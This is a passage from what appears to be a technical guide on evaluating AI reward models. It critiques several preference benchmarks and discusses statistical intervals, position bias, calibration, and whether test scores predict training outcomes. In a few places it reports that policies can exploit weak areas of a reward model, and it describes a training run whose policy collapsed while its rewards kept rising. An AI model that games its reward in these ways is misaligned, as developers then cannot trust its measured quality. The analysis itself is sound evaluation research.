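| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

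Only one generative model reached 81.8%, and only in English. The three generative models averaged 64.6% across both languages, so on a like-for-like comparison they lead scalar models by 12 points, not 29. In English, the best scalar model matched the second-best generative one.

Two of the English results are also suspicious. AceMath-7B, a reward model for maths, and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, a much larger general-purpose one, have the same accuracy to one decimal place in seven of the eight genres. In the eighth, they score 48.0% and 49.0%. Unrelated models would almost never match this closely, so someone probably copied one row over the other.

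The error hardly affects the overall average. If the true figure for one of the two models were between 40% and 70%, the scalar average would be between 51.9% and 55.6%. The error matters more for the claim that larger scalar models are no better than smaller ones, because Skywork-Gemma is the only large one.

Ying and colleagues also stress how much each model's accuracy varies between genres. AceMath, for example, scored 18.2% on Chinese poetry. But almost every score reported for Chinese poetry is a multiple of one-eleventh, so the genre seems to have only 11 pairs, of which AceMath got two right.

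### How well WritingPreferenceBench isolates style

The rule that two of three annotators must agree excludes little. If nobody gives both responses the same score, at least two of the three will always agree on which is better. Ties do occur on a four-point scale, but annotators scoring at random would still pass the rule on 63% of pairs. The one-point gap is stricter: if it applies to average scores, about 37% of random pairs would meet it. With about 100 responses to each prompt before screening, careless annotators could still have produced many pairs that passed. But these annotators were trained, and a model could hardly reach 81.8% if the labels were mostly noise.

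The pairs aren't closely matched in length either. In English, the chosen responses average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long responses account for much of this gap, but the medians also differ, at about 960 and 790. The difference in length evidently didn't help most of the scalar models, but it may have helped the models that did well.

Some objective faults probably remain too. Under the scoring guide, a response in the wrong language or with awkward wording can score 1, which is also the median score of the rejected Chinese responses. Some pairs may therefore test whether a reward model detects a mistake, which the screen was meant to prevent.

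Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, tested mostly newer judge models on 263 of the pairs. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 64%, so judge models still seem to do poorly. Giving the judges a rubric made almost no difference on average.

Some judges' choices depended heavily on the order of the responses. When shown each pair in both orders, GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself by picking the same position both times on 79% of pairs. Kimi-K2.6 did this on 11%. A judge that usually picks the first response would look accurate in a test that usually put the better response first. Running RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B on every pair in both orders would show whether its 81.8% accuracy reflects the writing rather than the order.

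### LitBench

LitBench uses readers' votes instead of trained annotators. The stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one person posts an idea, others reply with stories, and readers vote for the ones they like. Votes depend on more than the quality of the writing, so Fein and colleagues applied several filters:

1. They removed stories with fewer than 10 votes, because small counts are unreliable. They also removed stories of fewer than 50 words or more than 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words).
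2. They paired stories written for the same prompt, and kept a pair only if the vote counts differed by at least 25%.
3. They required the winning story to be the later one. An earlier story has more time to collect votes, so it may win for that reason alone.
4. They balanced the lengths.

This left 2,480 test pairs, all with stories from 2023 or later. A separate set of 43,827 training pairs contains only stories from before 2023.

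To check the filters, the researchers trained small reward models on less carefully filtered data. Without the rule about posting times, accuracy on the test levelled off at 65%. Without length balancing, it reached 70%, but the reward model was strongly biased toward longer stories. Both training sets were much larger than the filtered one, so the extra data didn't make up for the confounds.

The best scalar model and the best generative model trained on the filtered pairs were both 78% accurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best of ten judge models, at 73%. The researchers tried several prompts for the judges, including some for predicting Reddit votes, and used the ones that worked best.

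Some confounds remain. A well-known author may get votes from regular readers, and a joke may attract more votes than a careful story. The researchers read 50 pairs and found that many winners had a twist or surprising humour. LitBench therefore measures what the forum's readers enjoy, which only partly overlaps with good writing.

### Why both results can be right

Different scalar models scored 52.7% on WritingPreferenceBench and 78% on LitBench. For LitBench, Fein and colleagues trained theirs on stories from the same forum as the test stories. For WritingPreferenceBench, Ying and colleagues used existing reward models that had no special training in creative writing, including one for maths.

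Comparing the judge models removes most of this difference, since neither group of researchers trained them. The best judge scored 73% on LitBench and 68.7% on the English part of WritingPreferenceBench. The judges averaged about 67% and 55%, although the two sets of models differ. LitBench therefore seems easier even for models without special training.

The labels may explain why. Reddit stories come from amateurs of very different ability, and a winning story has at least 14 votes. WritingPreferenceBench compares responses from language models after removing the worst ones, and its labels depend on three people. The annotators also looked for originality, while Reddit's readers could vote for anything they liked.

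A reward model trained on LitBench doesn't transfer well to other writing comparisons. Fein and colleagues tested their best model on five other sets, most of which involve edited drafts or text from language models. It scored between 47% and 54% on four of them and 67% on the fifth.

They also had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write new stories for 40 prompts, and asked 46 people to compare the ones that the reward model ranked best and worst. People chose the higher-ranked story 56.4% of the time. The researchers regard this as support for the model, but these pairs should have been the easiest ones, since they came from opposite ends of its ranking. (The figure counts individual choices, so agreement with the majority may have been higher.)

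Both results fit the view that a reward model can learn what a particular audience likes in a particular kind of text, but learns little about creative writing from general training. Researchers could check this by running the LitBench models on WritingPreferenceBench, and by training a new model on some of that benchmark's prompts and testing it on the rest.

The two papers conflict over the value of written reasoning. When Fein and colleagues trained a generative model to explain its choice before giving it, its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%. Their evidence is stronger because they compared models trained on the same pairs, while Ying and colleagues compared reward models that differ in their training data as well as in whether they reason. Two of the generative models in that second comparison are the same size and both write out reasons, yet they scored 56.8% and 81.8% in English, so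 something other than reasoning must account for that gap.

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, also found that scalar-style classifiers generalised better than generative models trained on the same data.

### Arena votes, long responses and legal work

The human-preference part of PPE is not designed to isolate one quality. Frick and colleagues took 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena, with votes from 6,120 people on responses from 20 language models. They sampled the votes so that each language model appeared about equally often, removed personal information and harmful conversations, and excluded ties when calculating accuracy. The prompts are in more than 121 languages, although 55% are in English.

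This gives developers a test with natural requests, natural responses and real users' choices. Length and format may influence the votes, but they are part of what the test measures. If voters like long answers, a reward model has to favour long answers to predict their votes. A high score therefore shows that a reward model matches the voters' preferences, but not which features of the responses it relies on.

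Responses in Long-form RewardBench average about 3,000 tokens, compared with 312 in RewardBench 2. The benchmark covers question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, writing and reasoning. In one experiment, Huang, He and colleagues varied the position of an error and the length of the response around it. Both were related to how well reward models did, but the pattern differed between classifiers and generative models. A reward model that detects a mistake in a short answer may therefore miss the same mistake on the last page of a long report. Chen, Dong and colleagues point out that most of the labels came from judge models, so a judge may score well by sharing those models' biases.

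*LegalRewardBench* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses both experts and a language model to label 1,331 pairs of answers to legal tasks, from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment. Every task has a reference answer, which legal annotators used to write a rubric. A program scored the answers to tasks with a checkable result, and a language model used the rubric to score the rest. An annotator then reviewed each pair, and the researchers kept it only if the annotator agreed with the automatic score. In a blind recheck of 5% of the pairs, people agreed 79% of the time.

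Keeping only these pairs makes the labels more reliable, but it removes cases where the automatic scoring was wrong. The remaining pairs may be easier for language models than legal work in general. This could partly explain why general-purpose judge models, led by Claude Opus 4.7 at 86.9%, beat most of the specially trained reward models. The chosen answers are also longer, averaging 643 in length compared with 482 for the rejected ones.

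A developer can use the reference answers to test whether a reward model fails because it doesn't know the law. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 80.5% to 88.7% when the prompt included the reference answer, and the other four models also improved. On document drafting, though, two of the five models did worse with the reference. Unlike a statute, which has one correct wording, an indictment can be written well in many ways, so a judge model may penalise a sound draft for differing from the example.

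## Scoring a reward model on the test set

To score a reward model, a developer runs it on every test pair and counts how often it picks the chosen response. The count depends on details that papers often leave out, so the developer should settle them before seeing any results:

1. For a judge model or a generative reward model, choose one prompt and keep to it.
2. If the model reads the two responses together, run each pair in both orders.
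3. Decide how to count ties and outputs that contain no readable verdict.
4. Report the accuracy in each domain, with the number of pairs and a 95% interval.
5. Compare the accuracy with chance, which is 50% for pairs and 25% for one response in four, and with the human ceiling described earlier.

The prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Frick and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, using judging prompts from two popular tests. It picked the correct answer 68% of the time with one prompt and 59% with the other. For maths, the figures were 86% and 63%.

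Malik and colleagues tested each judge model in two ways, having it choose among four responses and rate each one separately, and reported the higher score. This gave every judge two chances to do well, while scalar models had only one.

### Position bias

A scalar model scores each response separately, so the order of the responses doesn't matter. A model that reads both responses together may favor the first or the second regardless of content, a tendency called position bias.

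Frick and colleagues put the responses in random order when they tested judges on correctness. A judge that always picks the first response then scores about 50%, the same as one that guesses. A developer can tell the two apart by running each pair in both orders. The developer can then count a pair as right only if the judge picks the better response both times, or average the accuracy of the two orders.

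| Judge | Right in both orders | Average of the two orders |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first response | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses at random each time | 25% | 50% |
| Recognises the better response in 60% of pairs and otherwise picks the first | 60% | 80% |

Random guessing scores only 25% under the stricter rule, so a strict score of 45% is better than chance. Developers should publish both scores, because the gap between them is half the share of pairs on which the judge's verdicts conflict.

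The gap between average accuracy and the share of pairs judged correctly in both orders can be large. In the test by Chen, Dong and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 79% of the pairs, so it was right in both orders on at most 21% of them, and its average accuracy was at most 60.5%.

### Ties and missing verdicts

Scalar models rarely give two responses exactly the same score, but judges that rate responses from 1 to 10 often do. When the correct response received or tied for the highest rating, Malik and colleagues gave the judge one point divided by the number of responses with that rating, so a two-way tie earned half a point and a tie among all four responses earned a quarter. A judge that broke its ties at random would get the same score on average.

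A judge may also refuse to answer, or write a long analysis without reaching a verdict. Malik and colleagues mention that some companies' safety filters may have blocked requests in the safety domain. If the developer drops these cases, a model's score can rise because it failed to give a verdict on difficult pairs.

*Beyond Correctness*, the paper that introduced WritingPreferenceBench, seems to leave pairs out of some models' scores. Its scores for Chinese poetry fit 11 pairs, except for RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B's 90.0%, which fits 9 out of 10. The researchers probably left out a pair for which they had no verdict. Counting it as wrong would lower the score to 81.8%. Claude 4 Sonnet's scores for English poetry and English scriptwriting also seem to leave out one pair each.

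A sensible rule is to give half a point for a tie and no points for a missing verdict, and to report how many there were of each.

### Intervals for WritingPreferenceBench

With a different sample of test pairs, a reward model would get a slightly different score. If p is the accuracy and n is the number of pairs, the 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For accuracies near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points with the 1,200 English pairs and 4.0 points with the 600 Chinese pairs. RM-Mistral-7B, a scalar model, scored 62.6% in English, with an interval of about 60% to 65%, so it is well above chance.

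*Beyond Correctness* nevertheless describes scalar models as statistically indistinguishable from guessing, based on their average of 52.7% across both languages. The individual scores vary widely. In English, Skywork-Llama's 53.1% is just above chance, while the 46.8% reported for both AceMath and Skywork-Gemma is below chance by more than the margin of error. (One of these two rows is probably a copying error.) A model that scores 46.8% on 1,200 pairs is probably slightly favouring responses that the annotators rejected, rather than guessing. Averaging its score with another model's 62.6% gives a result near 50%, from which a developer can learn little about either model.

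The formula assumes that the pairs are independent. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) turned each RewardBench 2 prompt into three pairs with the same chosen response and treated them as independent. If a reward model underrates that response, it may get all three pairs wrong, so the formula's margin is too narrow. A developer can allow for this by randomly drawing as many whole prompts as the original set contains, with replacement. Repeating this 1,000 times and taking the middle 95% of the resulting accuracies gives a more realistic interval.

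### Genres with only 11 pairs

The abstract of *Beyond Correctness* illustrates how much individual models vary between genres with a range of 18.2% to 81.8%. However, both scores are for Chinese poetry, and they come from different models, AceMath and Skywork-Gemma.

The paper doesn't list the number of pairs in each genre, but readers can infer likely counts from the percentages. The reward models' Chinese scores fit 184 pairs for fiction, 120 for functional documents, 109 for humour, 105 for promotional writing, 47 for non-fiction, 13 for role-playing, and 11 each for poetry and scripts. These counts total 600, and with them AceMath would have 321 correct answers, which matches its reported average of 53.5%.

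The paper's description of the sizes can't be right, because at least 20 pairs in each of 51 categories in both languages would require at least 1,020 Chinese pairs. The judge models' scores also fit slightly different sizes, such as 59 non-fiction pairs instead of 47, so the researchers may have sorted the pairs differently for the two sets of results. It would be safer to count the pairs in the dataset before relying on the genre scores.

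The simple margin is inaccurate for very small samples. The Wilson interval works better, with z = 1.96:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath, Chinese poetry | 2 of 11 | 18.2% | 5% to 48% |
| Skywork-Gemma, Chinese poetry | 9 of 11 | 81.8% | 52% to 95% |
| AceMath, Chinese fiction | 101 of 184 | 54.9% | 48% to 62% |
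| RM-Mistral, all English pairs | 751 of 1,200 | 62.6% | 60% to 65% |

A model that guesses on 11 pairs has a 6.5% chance of getting at most 2 or at least 9 right. The researchers tested 21 models, so even if all of them had guessed, one or two would probably have had a score this extreme.

Small genres also inflate the variation between genre scores. If a reward model's true accuracy were 50% in every genre, chance alone would give its eight scores a standard deviation of about 10 points with the Chinese genre sizes above. The paper reports standard deviations of 8.2 to 11.3 points for the four scalar models in Chinese, so these results provide almost no evidence that the models are better at some genres than others.

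The English evidence is stronger because the genres have more pairs. English fiction seems to have more than 300, so a score of 33.9% on it is much too low to be chance, although the copying error makes it unclear which model the score belongs to.

The larger version of RM-R1-DeepSeek is more consistent than the smaller one in English, where the standard deviation falls from 7.2 to 5.5, but less consistent in Chinese, where it rises from 9.8 to 13.2. The paper reports that the larger version is more consistent, with a fall from 9.8 to 5.5, but this compares the smaller version's Chinese figure with the larger version's English figure.

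### The Ties score

As in the rainbow example, the Ties score in RewardBench 2 depends on whether every good reply scores higher than every bad one, and whether the gap between good and bad replies is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring good ones. The table applies these conditions to two good questions for the pupil who added the fractions wrongly, and to the bad reply "2/5 is right, well done".

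| Good replies | Bad reply | Good replies all higher? | Gap between good and bad | Gap among good replies | Larger gap between good and bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 and 1.8 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 2.1 and 1.2 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.3 | 0.9 | No |
| 2.1 and 0.8 | 0.9 | No | −0.1 | 1.3 | No |

An ordinary accuracy test would treat the top two rows as equally good.

Malik and colleagues combine the two checks into a weighted score but don't give the weights. Multiplying all of a model's scores by ten wouldn't change the result, so the measure can compare reward models that use different scales. It may favour judges that give whole-number ratings, because a judge that gives every good answer a 9 has no gap among them.

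### Calibration

A reward model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right on about 70% of the pairs where it is 70% confident.

To test this for WildReward, Peng and colleagues used the normal part of RM-Bench. They converted the difference between two scores into a confidence level:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(a × score difference + b))

They chose a and b to fit half of the data and tested the result on the other half. They measured the expected calibration error, which is the average difference between confidence and accuracy across groups of pairs with similar confidence. For example, if a model is 80% confident on 100 pairs but gets 70 right, and 60% confident on another 100 and gets 60 right, the error is (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 percentage points. WildReward's error was 2.76 points, compared with 8.81 for ArmoRM.

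If a reward model is well calibrated, a developer can use its score differences to decide which verdicts to check. When Peng and colleagues kept only pairs with a score difference above 0.2, about half of the pairs remained, and accuracy on them was 87%. Accuracy on the other half must have been roughly 70%, so a developer could send those pairs to people or a stronger model.

But the result may not carry over to tasks without an answer key, because Peng and colleagues used RM-Bench's labels to choose a and b. A developer of a writing assistant would have to refit them to people's votes on writing. If people split 60/40 on a pair of responses, the model should then be 60% confident in the one the majority preferred. The standard reward models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained failed this kind of test because they were about as confident on pairs people disagreed about as on pairs they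 agreed about.

A model can have a low calibration error and still be inaccurate. A model that was 60% confident on every pair and right on 60% of them would have no calibration error, but its confidence would be useless for deciding which pairs to check.

Pairwise tests also can't show whether scores are comparable between prompts. Adding 5 points to the score of every reply about maths wouldn't change the accuracy, but it could let bad replies past a rule that blocks any reply with a score below 3. Peng and colleagues' test on 948 separate WildChat responses can detect this problem, although its labels have the weaknesses described earlier. Frick and colleagues also measure how well scores separate correct responses from incorrect ones, but they first rescale the scores for each prompt to run from 0 to 1, which hides differences between prompts.

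### Tests built on model disagreement

When two reward models judge the same pairs, only the pairs on which they disagree help to show which is better. Suppose model A alone is right on 150 of 1,200 pairs, model B alone is right on 110, both are right on 600, and both are wrong on the rest. Their accuracies are 62.5% and 59.2%, a difference of 3.3 points. The margin of error for that difference is √(150 + 110 − 40²/1,200) × 1.96 / 1,200, or about 2.6 points, so model A is probably better. This holds even though each accuracy has a margin of almost 3 points and the two intervals overlap.

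Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, looked for such disagreements deliberately. They took 1,000 prompts from a pool based on six existing tests, rewrote them to make them less familiar, and collected five responses to each. Ten scalar models scored the responses, and the researchers rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1. For every two reward models, they then chose the ten pairs of responses with the largest value of:

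|(A's score for response 1 − A's score for response 2) − (B's score for response 1 − B's score for response 2)|

Suppose reward model A scores the tutor's question 0.9 and the bare answer 0.3, while reward model B scores them 0.4 and 0.7. The difference is 0.6 for A and −0.3 for B, so the value is |0.6 − (−0.3)| = 0.9. Ten reward models form 45 combinations, and with ten pairs of responses for each, the test had 450 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4 judged which response in each pair was better. Labelling every possible pair would have taken 10,000 judgements.

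The ranking was very different from the one on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had the highest average in Malik and colleagues' results, came last and agreed with Claude on only 24.9% of pairs. The older Skywork-Gemma-2-27B came first with 91.6%.

These percentages don't show how accurate the models would be on ordinary pairs. When two models prefer different responses, one is right and the other is wrong, so the average over all ten models was close to 50% (49.9%). Each model took part in only about 90 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of roughly 10 points. The models in fourth, fifth and sixth place scored 49.9%, 48.3% and 44.1%, so their order could easily be due to chance.

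The rescaling could also let one unusual score lower a reward model's rank. If a model gives one response an extremely low score, its other scores bunch together near 1 and the differences between them become tiny. The formula will then mostly select pairs where the other model's two scores are far apart, which are probably the pairs that model judges most accurately.

Claude's judgements seem reliable for these prompts. On 200 of the pairs, it agreed with the majority of three language researchers 94.5% of the time. This suggests that most pairs had a clearly better response, which is plausible because the prompts came partly from tests of maths, coding and general knowledge. For tutoring or creative writing, a developer should have experts or users judge the pairs instead.

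Luo and colleagues also trained a reward model on 4,500 such pairs. They report that its average score on RewardBench 2 rose by 3.1 points, but the six domain scores they list rose by only 1.2 points on average.

A developer can use disagreements to find weaknesses or to choose between similar models. To estimate how often a model will be right in practice, the developer still needs a random sample of the prompts and responses the model will judge.

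### Reading scores of 60% to 70%

Almost every model scores between 60% and 70% on the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), which uses votes from Chatbot Arena. The eight conventional reward models that Peng and colleagues tested scored between 59.2% and 64.6%. Lai and colleagues found that general judge models, including some of the strongest available in 2025, scored only slightly higher. The table compares their results on PPE with those on RewardBench 2.

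| Judge model | RewardBench 2, as pairs | PPE, human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.1% | 69.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% | 69.2% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 92.6% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 85.3% | 60.4% |

The RewardBench 2 figures look especially high because Lai and colleagues compared two responses at a time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5% on the original test, which uses four responses.

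Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the labels. RewardBench 2 labels are mostly based on which response is correct, while each PPE label is one visitor's vote. In the earlier example, the ceiling for single votes was 75%. With that ceiling, a score of 65% would be 60% of the way from guessing (50%) to the best possible score.

The ceiling for PPE is unknown, because a single vote doesn't show how many other people would agree. A developer could estimate it by showing a few hundred of the pairs to more people, although those people wouldn't know what the original visitor wanted. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score suggests that the ceiling is at least about 70%, unless the model saw some of the votes in training. If so, a reward model that scores 62% could improve by at least about 8 points, but not necessarily by much more.

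Some differences between models are too large to be chance. Gemini 3 Pro scored 7 points below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the margin of error with thousands of votes is about one point. Gemini 3 Pro may give more weight to correctness than voters do, in which case its lower score would not be a disadvantage for a tutor.

A reward model with low accuracy on single votes can still rank language models well. Frick and colleagues also use each reward model's choices to rank the 20 language models in PPE, and compare the result with the ranking from the votes. Each language model appears in about 1,600 comparisons, so random errors largely cancel out. But a consistent preference for long replies would place the wordiest models too high in the ranking, unless voters shared that preference.

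## Testing whether the score predicts training results

A test score measures how well a reward model judges existing responses. In use, the reward model picks among new responses or helps train a policy, so the score is useful only if it predicts how well the reward model will do these tasks. Researchers call this predictive validity. An entrance exam has predictive validity if the applicants with the highest marks later do best on the course.

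To measure how well a test predicts training results, researchers score several reward models on it, then use each one for selection or training with the same starting policy, prompts and settings. They measure the quality of the results and calculate its correlation with the test scores. Pearson's correlation is 1 if the two rise together in a straight line, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls in a straight line as the other rises.

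Each reward model supplies only one data point, so the correlations Ma and colleagues found with six reward models were very uncertain. Training a policy takes far more computation than running a test, so most studies compare only a few reward models. The table shows the main results of three studies, with approximate 95% intervals based on the number of reward models.

| Study | Reward models | Use | Test measure | Correlation with results | 95% interval |
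|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO training | Accuracy on human votes | 0.77 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 selection | RewardBench 2 score | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy on HelpSteer3 | 0.366 | −0.53 to 0.88 |
| Lai and colleagues | 7 | Reinforcement learning | Accuracy with sound reasons on HelpSteer3 | 0.947 | 0.68 to 0.99 |

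### Human votes on trained policies

In October 2024, Frick and colleagues published what they describe as the first reward-model test linked to people's preferences between policies trained using the reward models. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored the responses. Each reward model's top-scoring response to a prompt was paired, as the chosen response, with a rejected response picked at random from its ranking. The researchers used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, then put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena. Over six days, visitors cast 12,190 votes on these policies and three untrained models.

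Accuracy on the human-preference part of PPE was the best predictor of how well a policy did, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation peaked at 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to the kinds of prompt on which each reward model did worst. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weak area during training. Training results had almost no correlation with how well a reward model ranked the 20 language models in PPE, and a negative correlation with scores on the original RewardBench.

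However, the policies were not very different. Their Arena scores ranged from 1172 to 1216, which means visitors would prefer the best policy to the worst about 56% of the time. Untrained Llama scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no detectable improvement. The researchers also compared many measures and highlighted the best one, which tends to overstate that measure's correlation.

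The test pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes came from the same website, Arena. The study therefore shows that reward models that predict Arena votes well tend to produce policies that Arena's visitors like. A tutoring company would have to test separately whether the same scores predict what teachers prefer or what pupils learn.

### Best-of-16 selection and 17 training runs

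Malik and colleagues tested far more reward models by using them to select responses, which requires no training. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model, generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven existing tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. Across the reward models, the average quality of the selected responses had a correlation of 0.87 with the RewardBench 2 score.

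Six of the seven tests have answers that a program can check. They cover maths (two tests), coding, trivia, reasoning puzzles and instructions such as a word limit. Only AlpacaEval 2, which uses a judge model, has open-ended requests. The 0.87 correlation is therefore mostly evidence that reward models which recognise correct answers in one test also pick them in others. It is weak evidence that they would pick the better poem or the more useful reply to a pupil. The focus and ties domains of RewardBench 2 correlated less with the outcomes because, the researchers explain, none of the seven tests directly measures those skills.

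They also chose a fairly weak language model, because stronger ones got so many answers right that the choice of reward model made less difference. This is reasonable for comparing reward models, but a developer with a stronger language model may gain less from a high-scoring reward model.

In a second experiment, the researchers used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the policy (the model being trained) averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table groups the reward models by how they relate to the policy.

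| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Result of best-of-16 | Result of PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on a Tulu model, with training prompts like those used in PPO | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, with preference labels deliberately reversed | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
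| Built on Tulu, but with different training prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

In the first group, the reward models' test scores differed by almost 19 points, but the trained policies showed no clear difference, and their results all levelled off near 60. The three reward models built on Llama had the highest test scores and were the best at selection, yet the one with the top test score improved the policy by only 0.4 points.

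The RewardBench 2 score has a correlation of 0.72 with the PPO result across all 17 reward models, but −0.72 when the three that learned from reversed labels are excluded. The benchmark can evidently identify a broken reward model, but it didn't help choose among the working ones, because the highest scorers didn't suit the policy. The original RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE showed the same pattern.

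Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same line of models as the policy. They advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model instead of using the finished reward model. Their evidence is limited because all three reward models of a different origin were built on the same Llama model. That model and Tulu also descend from the same base model, so even a difference in later training seems to matter, though the experiment doesn't explain why.

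The PPO results are also the best that each run achieved at any point, over several settings, so a policy that improved and then got much worse would still look good in the table.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

In February 2026, Lai and colleagues reported a clearer case of test accuracy failing to predict training results. They compared two generative reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies on three tests differed by less than one percentage point. They used each one to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. A response received a reward of +1 if the reward model preferred it to a reference response from another language model, and −1 if it did not or if the response was much longer than the reference.

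The rewards rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B as the reward model, the policy kept improving on separate tests, but with RRM-32B its average score collapsed.

The researchers looked for an explanation in the reasons the reward models wrote. In one of their examples, a user says a presentation went terribly. One response is kind and uses bullet points, while the other is clinical. A reward model correctly prefers the kind response, but its written reason is that a bulleted list is easier to scan. Rewards from such a model could train a policy to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

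Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness, and measure it as the share of correct choices with reasons that don't match a reference explanation.

| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2, as pairs | PPE, human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM-32B, accuracy | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, accuracy | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |
| RRM-32B, correct choices with wrong reasons | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |
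| Qwen3-14B, correct choices with wrong reasons | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |

Multiplying accuracy by the share of correct choices with sound reasons gives a stricter score. On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B scores 0.747 × (1 − 0.590) = 30.6%, and Qwen3-14B scores 44.5%. Across the reward models the researchers used for training, this score correlated at 0.947 with policy quality, compared with 0.366 for ordinary accuracy.

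The large gap between these correlations comes from one reward model. The paper lists the average results of six policies, which range from 57.6 to 61.7. It doesn't list RRM-32B's, but a seventh result of about 54.8 reproduces both correlations. Without RRM-32B, the correlation is 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the stricter score. The stricter score is still the better predictor, but six reward models can't establish such a small difference. (The starting policy averaged 53.9, so the figure used for RRM-32B may come from before the worst of the collapse.)

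The reference explanations are another weakness. Gemini 3 Pro wrote them, then judged whether each reward model's reasons matched. It was also one of the models tested and had the lowest rate of wrong reasons on all three datasets, including 1.6% on PPE. It may reason well, but it was being compared with its own explanations. For HelpSteer3, Gemini based its explanations on comments by three annotators. Arena's voters left no reasons, so for PPE it had to invent a justification for each vote. People can prefer a response for several good reasons, but a reward model counts as wrong if it gives a different one from Gemini's.

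The researchers checked Gemini's matching against human judgements on 53 cases and report close agreement (an F1 score of 0.90, which accounts for both missed and false matches). All 53 cases came from HelpSteer3 and involved the same reward model, Qwen3-14B. A more convincing test would have people who hadn't seen Gemini's explanations write their own for a few hundred pairs, and use a different language model to do the matching.

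Two groups have found that training reward models for correct choices alone can make their reasons worse. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compares reward models' reasons with human judgements. It reports that rewarding sound reasons as well as correct choices raises accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench by an average of 5%. Lai and colleagues found that training for correct choices alone raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of correct choices with wrong reasons from 40.0% to 46.9%.

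### Accuracy and training results in creative writing

Most of this evidence comes from general chat or from tasks with checkable answers. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies creative writing. The researchers trained a large judge model on LitBench's Reddit stories, and it agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label more story pairs and trained smaller judges on those labels. Some of these judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing a story, and others gave only their choice.

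The judges that reasoned matched the large judge's labels more often than the judges that gave only a choice, at every size. But when the researchers used the smaller judges to train policies, the ones that gave only a choice produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons, measured by the highest rating each policy reached during training. Some reasoning judges also produced better policies if the researchers stopped training the judge before it reached its highest accuracy.

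This is a direct example of accuracy failing to predict results in an open-ended task, but the large judge also rated the policies' stories. It gives its choice without reasoning, and the researchers trained it in the same way as the smaller judges that won. Those judges may share some of its biases, which would inflate its ratings of the policies trained with them. A limited follow-up with a different judge model was inconclusive. Human readers could resolve the question by comparing stories from the eight pairs of policies.

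*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, also found that a higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better Arena-Hard result. It puts more weight on how easily a policy can exploit the reward model.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on the distances between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study these distances through reward variance. For each prompt, this is the average of

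(score − mean score)²

over the responses that the policy would write.

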